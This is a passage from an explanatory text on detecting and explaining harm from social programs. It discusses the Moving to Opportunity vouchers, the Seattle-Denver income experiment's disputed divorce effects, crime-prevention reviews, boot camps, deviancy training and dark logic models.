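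The effect appeared with both vouchers, but these were not independent tests, because the researchers compared both with the same control group. If the control boys happened to be doing unusually well, both vouchers would look harmful. The later interviews are better confirmation. The young people in the 2007 paper were in their twenties by then, so Kessler and colleagues studied different children, and again found that boys did worse with vouchers and girls mostly did better. However, some of these children were younger siblings of the first group, and all came from the same lottery, so a separate lottery would be a much stronger test.

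Krasnova and colleagues reanalysed the interviews from 2008 to 2010, so their study is not such a test. They combined the two voucher groups, left out Baltimore and included about 3,300 Black and Hispanic adolescents. Among boys, only PTSD increased clearly, by 2 percentage points (interval 1 to 4). The estimated effect on major depression was zero (interval −3 to 2). The doubling of boys' depression in the table therefore seems to depend partly on how researchers analyse the data.

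The evidence that girls and boys responded differently is strong, and the evidence that girls benefited is nearly as strong. The vouchers probably harmed boys during adolescence, but this is less certain, and the size of the harm is very uncertain.

Some recent summaries omit the harm. *Families Flourish*, a 2026 paper on a housing program, cites reviews of Moving to Opportunity and similar programs as documenting improvements in young people's health, including less depression and fewer behavioural problems. This fairly describes the results for girls, but not for boys.

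### Deciding whom to help move

A housing agency has to move a family's sons and daughters together. In a 2015 version of their paper, Chetty and colleagues suggested offering vouchers to families with young children, who had the most to gain. That advice is sensible for raising earnings, but the boys in Kessler and colleagues' study were all eight or younger at the time of the lottery, so moving early may not protect boys' mental health.

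The agency could tell parents about both results and let them choose. Many would probably still want to leave a place they considered dangerous. The agency could also offer a randomly chosen group of the families that move some extra help for their sons, such as support at a new school, and check whether those boys do any better.

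## Checking that a harmful result is real: the income experiments and divorce

Researchers can analyse the same trial and disagree about whether it found harm. In Moving to Opportunity, depression among boys appeared to double, but the effect disappeared when a later team analysed the interviews differently. Researchers also disagreed about a guaranteed income that seemed to break up marriages, and that dispute mattered far more politically.

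### The Seattle-Denver experiment

Between 1968 and 1978, the US government paid for four trials of a negative income tax, in which a family with no earnings receives a guaranteed sum and the payment shrinks as the family earns more. Suppose the guarantee is $3,800 a year and each dollar of earnings reduces the payment by 50 cents. A family that earns $2,000 receives $2,800, for a total income of $4,800, and a family that earns $7,600 receives nothing. The researchers mainly wanted to know how much less people would work.

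The largest trial took place in Seattle and Denver. It guaranteed a family of four between $3,800 and $5,600, when the median American family income was about $10,300. The researchers randomly assigned families to payments, to subsidized training and job counselling, to both, or to neither. Cain and Wissoker (1988), in *Marital Breakups in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment*, count 473 couples with children who got only the payments, 544 who got only the training, 870 who got both and 547 controls. About seven in ten of the couples in the program groups were enrolled for three years and the rest for five. The researchers later moved a few families to a 20-year plan.

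Reformers expected the payments to keep couples together. The main welfare program of the time, Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), supported poor single mothers but almost no married couples, so many people thought it encouraged fathers to leave. The lowest guarantee in Seattle and Denver gave a separated mother of two $3,200, about what AFDC would have paid her. So she had no new financial reason to leave her husband, and she could now get help if she stayed. The effect of the higher guarantees was harder to predict, because they gave more money both to couples and to women who left.

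### More separations at the lowest guarantee

In 1977, the sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that the payments had increased separations. Cain, in *The Income Maintenance Experiments the Issues of Marital Stability and Family Composition*, quotes their estimates for the first two years. Among couples offered the lowest guaranteed income, the annual probability of breaking up rose by 63 percent for black couples, 83 percent for Hispanic couples and 194 percent for white couples. The estimates shrank as more data came in. By 1980, Groeneveld, Tuma and Hannan, in *The Effects of Negative Income Tax Programs on Marital Dissolution*, found an increase only among black and white couples, and the final report in 1983 estimated that increase at 40 to 60 percent.

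Oddly, the lowest guarantee had the largest effect on separations, and the highest had almost none. The original team suggested that women found the experimental payments less shameful than AFDC, knew more about them and could get them without applying. Cain thought that quicker payments might lead a woman to leave some months earlier, but would rarely change whether she left. He also noted that many families already on AFDC refused to switch to the experimental payments even when these were larger, because they feared losing medical or housing benefits. This makes it less likely that they found AFDC very shameful.

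The case for harm would be stronger if larger payments had broken up more marriages. The reverse pattern doesn't refute it, since a large payment might relieve the money troubles that drive some couples apart. Chance may also explain some of the pattern, because each of the trial's eleven payment plans had only 23 to 70 couples with children who received payments without training.

### The Senate hearings

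The finding reached Congress while the Carter administration was proposing cash help for poor two-parent families. At a Senate hearing in 1978, a Labor Department official called the effects marginal. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan asked her whether a 60 percent increase was marginal. He said the country could live with men working a few hours less each week, but that "breaking up families is a large event".

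*Do income maintenance programs break up marriages?* (Cain and Wissoker, 1988) describes how critics of welfare kept citing the result in the 1980s. One of them, Martin Anderson, wrote that break-ups had increased by 169 percent for black couples and 194 percent for Hispanic couples. He may have mistaken ratios for increases. A separation rate that is 169 percent of the controls' rate is only 69 percent higher, close to the 63 percent in the first published article.

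The negative income tax had other opponents, so it is hard to tell how much the divorce finding contributed to its defeat. But Gilbert Steiner, who reviewed the hearings, thought the finding had persuaded key politicians that an affordable guaranteed income would weaken families.

### The reanalysis, choice by choice

Cain, an economist, and Wissoker obtained the data and nearly reproduced the original results. They then changed seven of the original team's choices. In *A Reanalysis of Marital Stability in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment* (1988), an early version of their 1990 article, they conclude that the payments had no effect on the rate of separation. The table shows how the estimate fell.

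| Couples and method | Separations compared with controls |
|---|---|
| Original analysis, black couples on five-year plans | 57% higher |
| Original analysis, white couples on five-year plans | 53% higher |
| Original analysis, all couples offered payments for three or five years | 20% higher |
| Couples with children, payments without training, all years | 13% higher |
| The same, adjusted for dropouts | 4% higher |
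| The same, also allowing for timing, after five years | 6% lower |

The largest change is between the second and third rows, and it requires no new statistics. The original team emphasized the five-year plans because it thought they were more like a permanent policy. But the black and white couples on those plans made up only a quarter of the couples offered payments. On the three-year plans, the same analysis gave increases of only 10 percent for white couples and 16 percent for black couples. Cain and Wissoker weighted each plan by its number of couples. When they allowed for the passage of time, they found no real difference between the three-year and five-year plans. Many more couples separated on the 20-year plan, which was the closest to a permanent policy, but with about 90 couples in each group the difference was not statistically significant.

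Cain and Wissoker also left out childless couples, about a tenth of the sample, because AFDC was only for families with children. This was sensible but probably had little effect on their results. When the original team analyzed only couples with children and adjusted for dropouts, the lowest guarantee still increased separations by 51 percent for white couples and 58 percent for black couples.

Whether to separate the payments from the training is harder to judge. Training might help a wife support herself, and about as many wives as husbands took part, so the combined effect of payments and training is not purely an effect of the money. However, nearly two thirds of the couples with children who received payments were also offered training. Evaluators can estimate the effect of the payments on these couples by comparing them with couples who got only training, since the two groups differ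 only in the payments. Cain's figures imply that the payments raised the separation rate by about 11 percent among couples without training and 21 percent among couples with it. Among black couples with training, the increase was about 52 percent. Looking only at couples without training therefore makes the effect of the money look smaller than it does in the experiment as a whole.

### Couples who dropped out

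About 20 percent of the control couples left the study, compared with 12 percent of couples in the other groups. Wives in the control group who separated had no financial reason to keep answering questions, while separated wives on the payment plan usually got more money if they stayed in the study.

This difference can create an apparent harm. For example, if 250 of the 1,000 couples in each group separate, the payments have no effect. But if 200 control couples drop out, and 60 of them separate without the researchers knowing, the researchers see 190 separations among the remaining 800 couples, or 24 percent. If 120 couples in the payment group drop out, and 16 of them separate, the researchers see 234 separations among the remaining 880, or 27 percent. They would report that the payments had increased the separation rate by about 12 percent.

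The example roughly follows Cain and Wissoker's assumptions. They supposed that controls who dropped out were 25 percent more likely to separate than those who stayed, and that dropouts from the payment group were half as likely. These assumptions reduced the estimated increase from 13 percent to 4 percent. Cain and Wissoker admit that the assumptions rest on theory, because nobody knows what happened to the dropouts. But the original team had suggested adjustments of similar size, about 10 percent for black couples and 5 percent for white couples.

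### Early separations and reconciliations

A short trial may also change when couples separate. A wife who would have left her husband in the fourth year might leave in the third, while the payments last. Her separation is counted in a three-year trial, but a similar one in the control group happens a year later and is missed. The payments would then appear to increase separations when they had only brought some forward.

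Cain and Wissoker found some evidence of this. The separation rate fell by about 14 percent a year among couples who got only payments and by 21 percent among those who got both payments and training, compared with 3 percent among the controls. The original team had tested for changes over time and found no significant ones. Cain and Wissoker's result was significant at the 5 percent level only when they ranked the groups by generosity and used a one-sided test. Their five- and seven-year projections depend on few couples, since only 30 percent of the sample took part for five years and 6 percent for seven.

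Cain and Wissoker's last change was to count couples who got back together. Of 624 wives who separated and stayed in the study, 184 reconciled with their husbands. Families on payments reported their circumstances every month, while control families reported every four months, and a separation of only a month could increase a family's payments. The trial was therefore more likely to record a brief separation in the payment group. When they included reconciliations, Cain and Wissoker estimated that wives who got only payments spent slightly more time with their original husbands than control wives did, though the difference was too small to mean much.

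### What remains in dispute

Hannan and Tuma published a reply in 1990, and Cain and Wissoker answered it. The two sides still disagreed about which couples' results best showed the effect of a permanent policy, whether the comparison should include training, and whether the effect faded.

The claim of a 40 to 60 percent increase is unreliable because it depends heavily on one part of the sample. But Cain and Wissoker's conclusion that the payments had no effect is also too strong. Most of their changes lowered the estimate, and other defensible choices would have lowered it less. By Cain's figures, the interval for payments without training runs from about 14 percent fewer separations to 43 percent more, before any adjustment for dropouts. That range is too wide to rule out the lower end of the original claim. The payments may well have caused some extra separations, particularly among black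 couples who were also offered training, but probably far fewer than Congress was told.

In their reanalysis, Cain and Wissoker still found that couples were less likely to separate when the wife could expect a larger payment if she left. They said their economic theory could not easily explain this.

### Whether more divorce is a harm

Even if the payments broke up marriages, the people in them may not have been worse off. A guaranteed income could let a woman leave a violent husband. Cain notes that economists usually presume people are better off when they have more options and choose a new one. This presumption works poorly for couples, because a wife can gain by leaving while her husband loses, and their children have little say. The trial counted separations but did not establish whether they improved anyone's life.

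Counting divorces can also mislead about a program's effect on children. Suppose 100 unmarried mothers would stay single under AFDC, which stops paying them if they marry. Under a negative income tax, 40 of them marry the fathers of their children, and 20 of those couples later separate. Separations rise by 20, but more children have lived with both parents, at least for a time. Cain notes that an experiment on existing marriages would miss this effect.

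Although an increase in separations is a good reason to look for harm, it is a poor measure of whether the payments did any. To find that out, an evaluator would have to ask wives and husbands separately about their safety, health and satisfaction, and follow the children for years. Moynihan's concern was still reasonable, since a separation often leaves children poorer.

### Results from other experiments

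The other income experiments offer little help in checking the Seattle and Denver result. In the rural trial, only about 2 percent of couples in each group separated, too few to show an effect. The trial in Gary, Indiana, found no effect, but Groeneveld's team set it aside because of flaws in its administration and data. The researchers who first analysed the New Jersey and Pennsylvania trial considered its results inconclusive, but Groeneveld's team reanalysed them and found an increase in separations. Both decisions could be right, but they brought the evidence closer to the team's own result from Seattle and Denver.

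A later Canadian trial, the Self-Sufficiency Project, paid single parents on welfare if they took full-time work. On average it had no effect on marriage, but it had opposite effects in its two provinces. Because the participants were single parents, the trial can't show whether money breaks up existing couples.

Research without random assignment also provides little evidence of a large effect. Hoffman and Duncan (1995) estimate in *The Effect of Incomes, Wages, and AFDC Benefits on Marital Disruption* that AFDC income had a relatively small effect on the chance of divorce. This evidence is weaker than a trial's because couples facing different benefits may also differ in other ways. Still, it makes a 50 percent increase in divorce from a similar level of support more surprising.

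### How many harmful results are false alarms

A reanalysis can test one claim of harm, but it doesn't show how often such claims are wrong. *When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) collected 645 results on crime from 574 studies covered by 15 systematic reviews. Of these results, 232 were significant benefits, 391 were null and 22 were significant harms.

If none of the programs had any effect, a 5 percent test would still produce some significant results by chance, and about half of them would appear harmful. That is 2.5 percent of 645, or about 16 false alarms. The 22 harmful results are only slightly more than this.

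But the same reasoning predicts only 16 beneficial results, and there were 232. Many of the programs therefore seem to have worked, and a program that reduces crime will rarely show a statistically significant increase in it. If about 216 of the results reflect real benefits, chance would produce about 11 harmful results among the other 429. By this estimate, about half of the 22 harmful results are real, although there is no way to tell from the calculation which ones.

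Besides chance, differences between the groups could have caused error, because only three of the 22 studies were randomized. In the other 19, the people in the program might have been more likely to offend from the start. Welsh and Rocque obtained 20 of the 22 studies and found that ten reported null or good results on other outcomes, so they don't call a program harmful on the basis of one bad result.

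Drug courts, which send offenders to supervised treatment, had five harmful results out of 154, close to the number expected by chance if none of them had any effect. Military-style boot camps had five out of only 43. Chance alone would produce about one, and would produce five or more less than one time in 200. The evidence is weaker because boot camps were singled out from 15 kinds of program, but they are still a better candidate for real harm than drug courts.

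### Harm that the count misses

Welsh and Rocque estimate that about one study in 26 finds harm, which they call a rather small risk. But this estimate includes only studies with a statistically significant harmful result, so the share of programs that do harm could be much higher.

Suppose a program raises reoffending from 40 to 50 percent, and its evaluators study 100 people in each group. They have about a three-in-ten chance of getting a significant result. If 40 of the 645 results came from programs and studies like this, about 12 would be significant. Programs with no effect would add about 10 false alarms. Nearly half of the 22 harmful results would be false, even though there would be 40 harmful programs, almost twice the number of harmful results.

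The trials of Scared Straight show the same problem. Welsh and Rocque count five of the seven as null results, although together the seven showed a significant increase in offending.

Unpublished studies make the true number harder to estimate. Of the 22 studies with harmful results, 15 appeared only in government reports or dissertations and two in books, so a reader who searched only journals would have found five. This fits McCord's warning that harmful results often go unreported. It doesn't prove that researchers or officials hid them, because Welsh and Rocque do not say how many of the other studies were unpublished. Even a careful search can't find an evaluation that nobody wrote up. An agency that commissions a trial could reduce the problem by registering the trial publicly before it starts and promising to publish the result.

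### A checklist for claims of harm

- Find out who the program group was compared with and whether chance decided who was in each group. If some people left the trial, ask whether those who stayed were still comparable.
- Check that the researchers measured both groups in the same way and equally often. Monthly reports will reveal more short separations than reports every four months.
- See whether the headline figure covers everyone offered the program. If it comes from one subgroup, one plan or one year, look for the overall result.
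- Count the outcomes and subgroups the researchers tested, and find out which ones they had chosen in advance.
- Look for a reanalysis that makes different but reasonable choices. Examine the critic's choices as closely as the original ones.
- Ask whether the program caused more of the bad outcome or only made it happen sooner.
- Decide whether the outcome is bad for the people it happens to. Divorce may not be, while an early death clearly is.
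- Read the whole confidence interval. A null result is only reassuring if the interval excludes a harm large enough to matter.
- Search for other trials of the same kind of program, including unpublished ones, and see whether they lean the same way.

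## Finding out how a program does harm: boot camps and other group programs

Researchers with good evidence that a program did harm still need to find out how. If they know the cause, they can repair the program or spot the same danger in an untested one. Boot camps are a difficult case because results differ between camps. Welsh and Rocque counted five significant harms among 43 results for military-style camps, but some of the other camps did better than the alternatives.

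### Drill and discipline

In 1983, prison authorities in Georgia and Oklahoma opened the first boot camps for adult offenders, and juvenile camps followed. *Effects of Correctional Boot Camps on Offending* (Wilson, MacKenzie and Mitchell, 2005) describes the usual routine. Offenders often arrive as a platoon, have their heads shaved, and learn to stand at attention and call the guards by military titles. They rise early for drill and exercise, and anyone who misbehaves does push-ups on the spot. Many camps hold a graduation ceremony for families. Juvenile camps put less emphasis on hard labour, and the law requires them to provide schooling.

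Supporters hoped that a strict routine would teach young offenders self-control that would last after they left. The camps also appealed to politicians as a quick answer to overcrowding that promised to save money "without appearing to coddle criminals" (Bourque, Han and Hill, 1996). Critics thought that shouting at boys would prevent the trust that therapy needs. Another weakness in the theory is that a boy may obey at camp only because a guard is watching, and so may stop once he goes home.

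### Forty-three comparisons

Wilson and colleagues collected 32 studies with 43 comparisons between a camp and an alternative such as prison or probation. In their review, an odds ratio above 1 means the camp did better. The table inverts their ratios, so a ratio above 1 means more reoffending among people sent to camp.

| Comparison | Samples | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All camps | 43 | 0.98 (0.88–1.11) |
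| Juvenile camps | 17 | 1.06 (0.87–1.32) |
| Random assignment | 4 | 1.09 (0.72–1.64) |
| Camp or prison | 17 | 0.87 (0.76–1.00) |
| Camp or another residential program | 16 | 1.00 (0.83–1.20) |
| Camp or probation | 3 | 1.79 (1.19–2.70) |
| Juvenile camps with counselling | 14 | 0.98 (0.83–1.15) |
| Juvenile camps without counselling | 3 | 1.47 (1.09–1.96) |

On average, the camps made almost no difference to reoffending. If 50 in 100 offenders would reoffend without a camp, the interval for all camps is 47 to 53 reoffending after attending one. For juvenile camps, the interval is 47 to 57, so moderate harm is possible.

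The effect of a boot camp seems to depend heavily on the sentence it replaces. Camps did slightly better than prison and much worse than probation. If that is right, sending a boy to camp may help him slightly if he would otherwise have gone to prison, but may harm him if he would otherwise have stayed at home on probation. However, the probation result comes from only three samples, and Wilson and colleagues give it little weight.

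Three of the four randomized comparisons came from a federal project for juveniles. Camps in Cleveland, Denver and Mobile, Alabama, received funding in 1991, according to OJJDP, the juvenile justice office of the US Justice Department. In Cleveland, the boys sent to camp did worse than their controls, ranking sixth from the bottom in the review's chart of all 43 results. The evaluators had excluded boys who dropped out of the camp, which would normally make a camp look better than it was. The fourth trial, in California, was the only one to avoid serious problems with dropouts or missing data. Its result is near the middle of the chart, which suggests that the camp made little difference.

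All these figures concern offences after release, so they leave out harm done to boys inside the camps, however many camps a review includes. One of the 43 samples came from the camp in Bay County, Florida. In January 2006, 14-year-old Martin Lee Anderson died after guards there struck and restrained him. Florida closed its juvenile boot camps that year, and a jury later acquitted the staff of manslaughter.

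### What differences between camps can show

Results will differ between camps by chance, even if the camps are equally effective. Suppose a state runs 20 identical camps that have no effect, and tests each by comparing 60 boys who attend with 60 controls. If every boy has a 50% chance of reoffending, the camp with the best result would typically appear to cut reoffending by about 17 percentage points, and the camp with the worst would appear to raise it by about 17. Reporters who visited both camps could still write a convincing account of why one worked and the other failed.

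A standard measure of the spread between the 43 real results came to 152, while chance alone would give about 42. Something besides chance therefore separates the good results from the bad. It could be the camps themselves, the boys, the alternative sentence or how the evaluators chose their comparison groups.

Many people have suggested that camps need therapy and aftercare (supervision and help after release) to work. The review cannot show whether aftercare matters for juveniles, because all 17 juvenile samples came from camps that provided it. Camps without counselling did significantly worse than camps with it, but only three camps lacked counselling and two of them were in Colorado, so something else about Colorado's camps could explain the difference. This was also the only significant difference among ten comparisons of program features, so it could easily be due to chance.

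Wilson and colleagues classified Cleveland's camp as mainly rehabilitative, with counselling, drug treatment, education and aftercare, yet it had a worse result than the Mobile camp, which put less emphasis on treatment. This is evidence against the view that therapy is enough, but two camps cannot settle the question. A state could settle it by randomly assigning boys to a camp with intensive counselling or to the same camp without it.

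### New Zealand's military-style academy

In July 2024, New Zealand's children's agency, Oranga Tamariki, opened an academy for ten teenage boys with long records of serious offending. They spent twelve weeks in a youth residence with uniforms, marching, tutoring and group therapy. They then had nine months of support at home, starting with a mentor for 30 hours a week. An evaluation of earlier New Zealand academies, described in RNZ's report *A stack of evidence says boot camps aren't successful*, found them expensive and no better at reducing reoffending than ordinary youth residences.

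Oranga Tamariki's *Military-Style Academy Pilot* reported that seven participants reoffended seriously enough to return to residence, but still called the results encouraging. A government statement, Scoop's *Military-Style Academy Pilot Closes*, credited initiatives such as the academy with a "huge role" in reducing the country's number of serious young offenders. The academy took about ten boys, so it could have lowered that number by about ten at most.

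Oranga Tamariki's *Final evaluation report Military-Style Academy Pilot* (2025) compares nine of the boys with nine others who had similar records and the same kind of court order. Six of the academy boys committed fewer offences in the six months after release than in the six months before custody. So did seven of the matched boys and about three quarters of all 51 other boys with that order. Courts had locked these boys up after a period of heavy offending, so most of them would probably have improved without the academy.

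The academy did best on the seriousness of each boy's worst offence, which fell for six academy boys and two matched boys. If the academy had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 15 percent of the time, and this was one of three measures. The academy boys were also slower to reoffend, though most had done so within two months. The results are compatible with either a useful benefit or a serious harm.

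In March 2026, the agency was about to begin another pilot (Pearse, 2026, *Second young offender bootcamp pilot to begin as proposed law delayed*). A lottery among eligible boys would make the next comparison fairer, but the small number of boys would still be a problem. Detecting a rise in reoffending from 40 to 50 percent would require about 390 boys per group, and one group alone would fill 39 academies of this size.

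### Young people who encourage one another

Boot camps, residences and many counselling programs bring troubled teenagers together. This can lead to deviancy training, in which young people reward one another for talk of rule-breaking and so encourage more of it. For example, a boy describes stealing a car, the others laugh, and he learns that stealing cars makes him popular.

In 1999, the psychologist Thomas Dishion, with Joan McCord and François Poulin, used this idea to explain the harm McCord had found among the Cambridge-Somerville boys. Most of the help in that study was individual, but some boys also went to summer camp. Gottfredson reports that boys who went once did no worse than their matched controls. Among those who went more than once, the ratio of bad outcomes was 10 to 1, which presumably means that for every pair in which only the control did badly, there were ten in which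 only the camper did.

A coin toss decided which boys got counsellors, but the counsellors then chose who went to camp and may have sent boys who were already getting into trouble. If a third of the controls did badly, and the matching was no better than chance, this selection could explain the whole gap only if five in six of the repeat campers were heading for a bad outcome before camp. The counsellors probably could not predict that well. But few boys can have gone more than once, so luck may have inflated the gap, and selection could account for much of what remains.

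Weiss, Caron and colleagues raise further objections in *Iatrogenic Effects of Group Treatment for Antisocial Youth*. The camps were not full of high-risk boys, so there was less bad company to learn from. The bad outcomes included schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which boasting among campers is unlikely to cause. Dishion's team had found that early predictions of delinquency were similar for campers and other boys, but those predictions were based on family background, not on how the boys behaved once the program began. Finally, follow-ups soon after the program showed no harm. This last objection is weaker, because a comparison of all the counselled boys could easily miss harm to the few who went to camp repeatedly.

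Work with street gangs raised a similar suspicion. In Los Angeles in the 1960s, the sociologist Malcolm Klein studied a project in which youth workers organized meetings, sports and outings for gang members. Recorded offending rose, and Klein thought the activities had made the gangs more cohesive. In a later project, workers stopped the group activities and arrests fell. Neither project assigned gangs at random, so other changes in the neighbourhoods could explain both results.

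Gottfredson's team looked for deviancy training directly. They randomly assigned 447 pupils at five middle schools to either an after-school program or a monthly recreational event, and found no significant difference in conduct after a year. Observers also recorded about 3,000 five-minute intervals of the program. When pupils were violent, 78 percent of their peers' responses encouraged them, and 80 percent of the adults' responses were neutral. Peers encouraged defiant or inappropriate behaviour more often in loosely organized activities (69 to 76 percent of responses) than in lessons (55 to 57 percent).

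There was also more violence during loosely organized activities. Deviancy training would explain that, but the violence could also have caused the disorder, since a fight can disrupt an orderly activity. Pupils did reward one another for misbehaving while adults were in the room, but the observations don't show that this made the pupils behave worse afterwards.

### The case against deviancy training

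Weiss and colleagues accept that friends encourage one another to break rules in everyday life. They doubt that a treatment group adds much, because the teenagers in it probably have delinquent friends already and spend far more time with them. Teenagers spend about a third of their waking hours with peers, or roughly 450 hours in twelve weeks, and a weekly 90-minute group would take up 18 of those hours. However, talk about breaking rules may have more influence when an adult permits it than when it happens on a street corner, and Weiss and colleagues know of no research that has compared the two.

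They also think that the studies usually cited against groups are weak. In one trial, teenagers in groups reported more smoking than the controls, but breath tests showed no significant difference. In another, young offenders who got group counselling from barely trained volunteers had more contact with the police, but so did those who met with a volunteer one-on-one. Of five evaluations of a method called Guided Group Interaction, only one suggested harm, and in that one, judges had assigned boys with worse records to the group treatment than to probation.

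Weiss and colleagues tested the idea more broadly by combining 66 studies of treatment for behaviour problems, covering 115 treated groups of young people. Treatments with a peer group had an average benefit of 0.79 standard deviations, compared with 0.68 for treatments without one. Peer-group treatments were also less likely to have a harmful result (8 percent, compared with 12 percent), a significant difference. The researchers then checked whether groups did worse with longer treatment, different kinds of therapy, more boys or only antisocial members. Seventeen of their 18 tests did not support the idea that groups do harm. The exception was a marginal result in which the risk of harm from group treatment peaked at age 11, when deviancy training might be expected to begin.

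The worst results were expected in groups made up entirely of aggressive or delinquent children between 10 and 14. Even in those groups, the average effect was a benefit of 0.52 standard deviations, and one result in 11 was harmful. This is good evidence that a well-run therapy group usually helps.

The review by Weiss and colleagues is less informative about boot camps and youth clubs. Of the group treatments, 87 percent used behavioural methods such as teaching social skills, so most were probably more orderly than time in a dormitory or on a snack break. Only six included both well-behaved and antisocial children, too few for a good test of whether mixing them helps. The review also found signs that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished. And a group can benefit its members on average despite some deviancy training, if the benefits of the therapy outweigh the harm from the boasting.

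The argument about time also fails for boot camps, where boys live with other offenders day and night. Boys in prison or a youth residence do too, so deviancy training would make a camp look worse than probation, where boys stay at home, but not worse than those alternatives. The results in the table fit this pattern, but they include only three probation samples, so they are no more than a hint.

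### Wrong theory or poor delivery

When a program fails, its supporters often blame the way staff ran it. Evaluators call it implementation failure when participants did not receive the program as planned, and theory failure when they did but the program still failed because its designers were wrong about what would help.

The New Zealand academy had many delivery problems. Officials began designing it in March 2024 and took in the first boys four months later. They could not arrange a specialist drug and alcohol counsellor. Therapy often lapsed when the boys went home, and things the agency had promised for their new living arrangements arrived late. RNZ (2025) reports that an earlier program had many of the same problems, and that the academy's lead official blamed the short timetable for some of them.

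But the military part seems to have gone roughly as planned. The boys had no physical fights during the twelve weeks, whereas fights were regular in other youth residences. If order inside the residence led to fewer offences outside, these boys should have reduced their offending more often than the matched boys, but they did not. This points towards theory failure, though the evidence is weak because there were only nine boys, and staff attributed much of the calm to the group's stable membership.

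Better delivery can make a harmful program worse. Gottfredson's after-school program included a course called All Stars, which asks pupils to talk openly about drugs and other risky behaviour. The group leader who followed the course most faithfully, and got on best with the pupils, also tended to smile or laugh at their stories of breaking the rules. At that leader's site, pupils in the program came to see such behaviour as more common and acceptable than the controls did, by about 0.3 standard deviations. At the other sites the difference was near zero. Gottfredson warns that this could be a fluke, but another team saw the same pattern in the Reconnecting Youth course. The teachers who followed that course most faithfully gave the most encouragement and had the worst results.

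Poor delivery is a better explanation for a missing benefit than for harm. A boy who misses half of his counselling sessions should get less out of them, but he has no obvious reason to end up worse off than a boy who was never offered any. He could still be worse off if the staff replaced the missed sessions with something harmful, or if going to the program made him lose something he already had.

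An evaluator can separate the two kinds of failure by measuring each step. For a boot camp, she would record how much drill and counselling the boys received, whether their self-control improved, and whether they reoffended. If the boys got the full program and gained self-control but offended as much as the control group, the theory that discipline reduces crime is wrong. Comparing well-run camps with badly run ones can mislead, because good staff may choose to work where the boys are easier to manage.

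### Labels, expectations and lost support

Harm has several possible explanations besides deviancy training. One is that a program may label a boy as a delinquent, so that teachers and police watch him more closely and he begins to think of himself that way. Finckenauer suggested something similar for Scared Straight. Unlike deviancy training, labelling could cause harm even in one-to-one programs. It is a less convincing explanation for the Cambridge-Somerville boys, because the staff had recruited "average" boys partly to avoid a stigma.

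McCord also proposed that the counselling had raised the boys' hopes too high. Gottfredson notes that this was the only one of her early explanations to get any support: in her 1981 study, the counselled men were more likely to be dissatisfied with their jobs and marriages. But fewer of them had reported white-collar jobs, so they may simply have had more reason to be dissatisfied.

Losing support seems a likely danger of boot camps. A boy who spends three months away may lose his place at school, a part-time job, or regular contact with an uncle who kept him out of trouble. McCord suggested that dependency is a related danger. A boy who relies on a counsellor for years may not learn to find help elsewhere, which would leave him with no one to turn to when the program ends.

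These causes can act together, and a trial that measures only arrests cannot separate them. Gottfredson has proposed an experiment that would isolate deviancy training. Every pupil would take the same prevention course, but classes would be randomly assigned either to discuss drugs freely or to have a teacher who discouraged pupils from talking approvingly about drugs. Any later difference in behaviour could be attributed to the approving talk.

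### A dark logic model for one boot camp

Designers of social programs often draw a logic model, a chart of how the program is supposed to work, step by step. In *Dark logic* (2015), the public health researcher Chris Bonell and his colleagues recommended also charting how the program might do harm, before the evaluation starts. This is close to the premortem that Kahneman and Klein recommend, but each imagined failure becomes something to measure.

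Suppose a county plans a twelve-week camp for 20 boys at a time. Its logic model is that drill will teach self-control, which will prevent crime. A dark logic model for the same camp might look like this.

| How the camp could do harm | What to check | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Boys boast about crimes in the dormitory and offend together after release | Each boy's friends before camp and six months after; arrests made in company | Supervise evenings; send boys from the same area to different intakes |
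| Guards injure a boy while punishing him | Injuries recorded by an outside doctor; private interviews with boys | Ban physical punishment; give boys a way to call someone outside |
| A boy loses his school place or his job | Whether he is enrolled or employed a month after release | Make the school hold his place |
| Judges send boys who would otherwise have stayed at home | Sentences for similar offences before and after the camp opens | Admit only boys already sentenced to custody |
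| Police watch the camp's graduates more closely | Arrests compared with the boys' own reports of offending | Keep the list of graduates from patrol officers |

The county should make the same checks, where they apply, on boys who did not go to the camp, since some of them will also lose their school places or make bad friends.

The county could also use the model to design the trial. If it thinks dormitory talk is the main danger, it could randomly assign some intakes to supervised evenings and others to free time. If deviancy training causes the harm, boys with free evenings should form more new friendships with offenders and then be arrested more often. The county would need many intakes, because boys who live together influence one another.

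A dark logic model can be wrong, just as the optimistic one can, because a committee can think of a dozen plausible harms that never happen. Measuring all of them would also produce false alarms. The county could pick the two or three it considers most serious or most likely and decide in advance how to respond to each. A serious injury caused by a guard would justify closing the camp without waiting for the trial's results, while a few new friendships between offenders would be a reason to change the evening schedule.

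## Recording the result and ending the program

A county that finds its boot camp does harm can close it, but the next county to plan one will not learn from this unless somebody records the result where officials will look. Evidence clearinghouses, which are public bodies or websites that rate programs by their evaluations, keep these records. The US Justice Department launched one, CrimeSolutions, in 2011, and by 2024 the site had rated more than 700 programs.

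### How Project Greenlight got its label

Project Greenlight prepared men in a New York City prison for release. Over eight weeks, staff taught them to apply for jobs, manage money and avoid going back to drugs, and put them in touch with services outside. The Vera Institute of Justice ran the project from February 2002 to February 2003, and its own researchers evaluated it, according to the institute's *Smoothing the Path from Prison to Home*.

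Researchers randomly assigned 348 men to Greenlight and 278 to the prison's existing, less ambitious program. They also followed 113 men, not randomly assigned, who were released from upstate prisons without such help. The Vera Institute of Justice reports that a year after release, the Greenlight men had returned to crime at higher rates than either of the other groups, and that most of the differences were statistically significant. Yet *Good Intentions Meet Hard Realities* (Wilson and Davis, 2006) found that the Greenlight men had more contact with services and knew more about their parole conditions, so the program had delivered at least some of what it promised.

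CrimeSolutions' *How We Rated Programs Prior to 2025* explains how the site used such a study to rate a program. Staff first checked that the study had a comparison group, measured crime or a related outcome, and dated from 2000 or later. (The date rule alone would exclude every trial in the review of Scared Straight, although the site rates general types of program separately, using meta-analyses.) A senior researcher then chose up to three of the most rigorous studies of the program. At least two reviewers scored each study on its design, its results, the program's theory, and how faithfully the program's staff had delivered it.

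The site used the scores to put each study in one of five classes. Studies in Classes 1 and 2 found benefits, those in Class 3 found significant harm, those in Class 4 found no significant effect, and those in Class 5 were too weak to support a conclusion. The site then combined the classes into a rating of Effective, Promising or Ineffective. A single study in either Class 3 or Class 4 made a program Ineffective. Greenlight had one study, presumably in Class 3.

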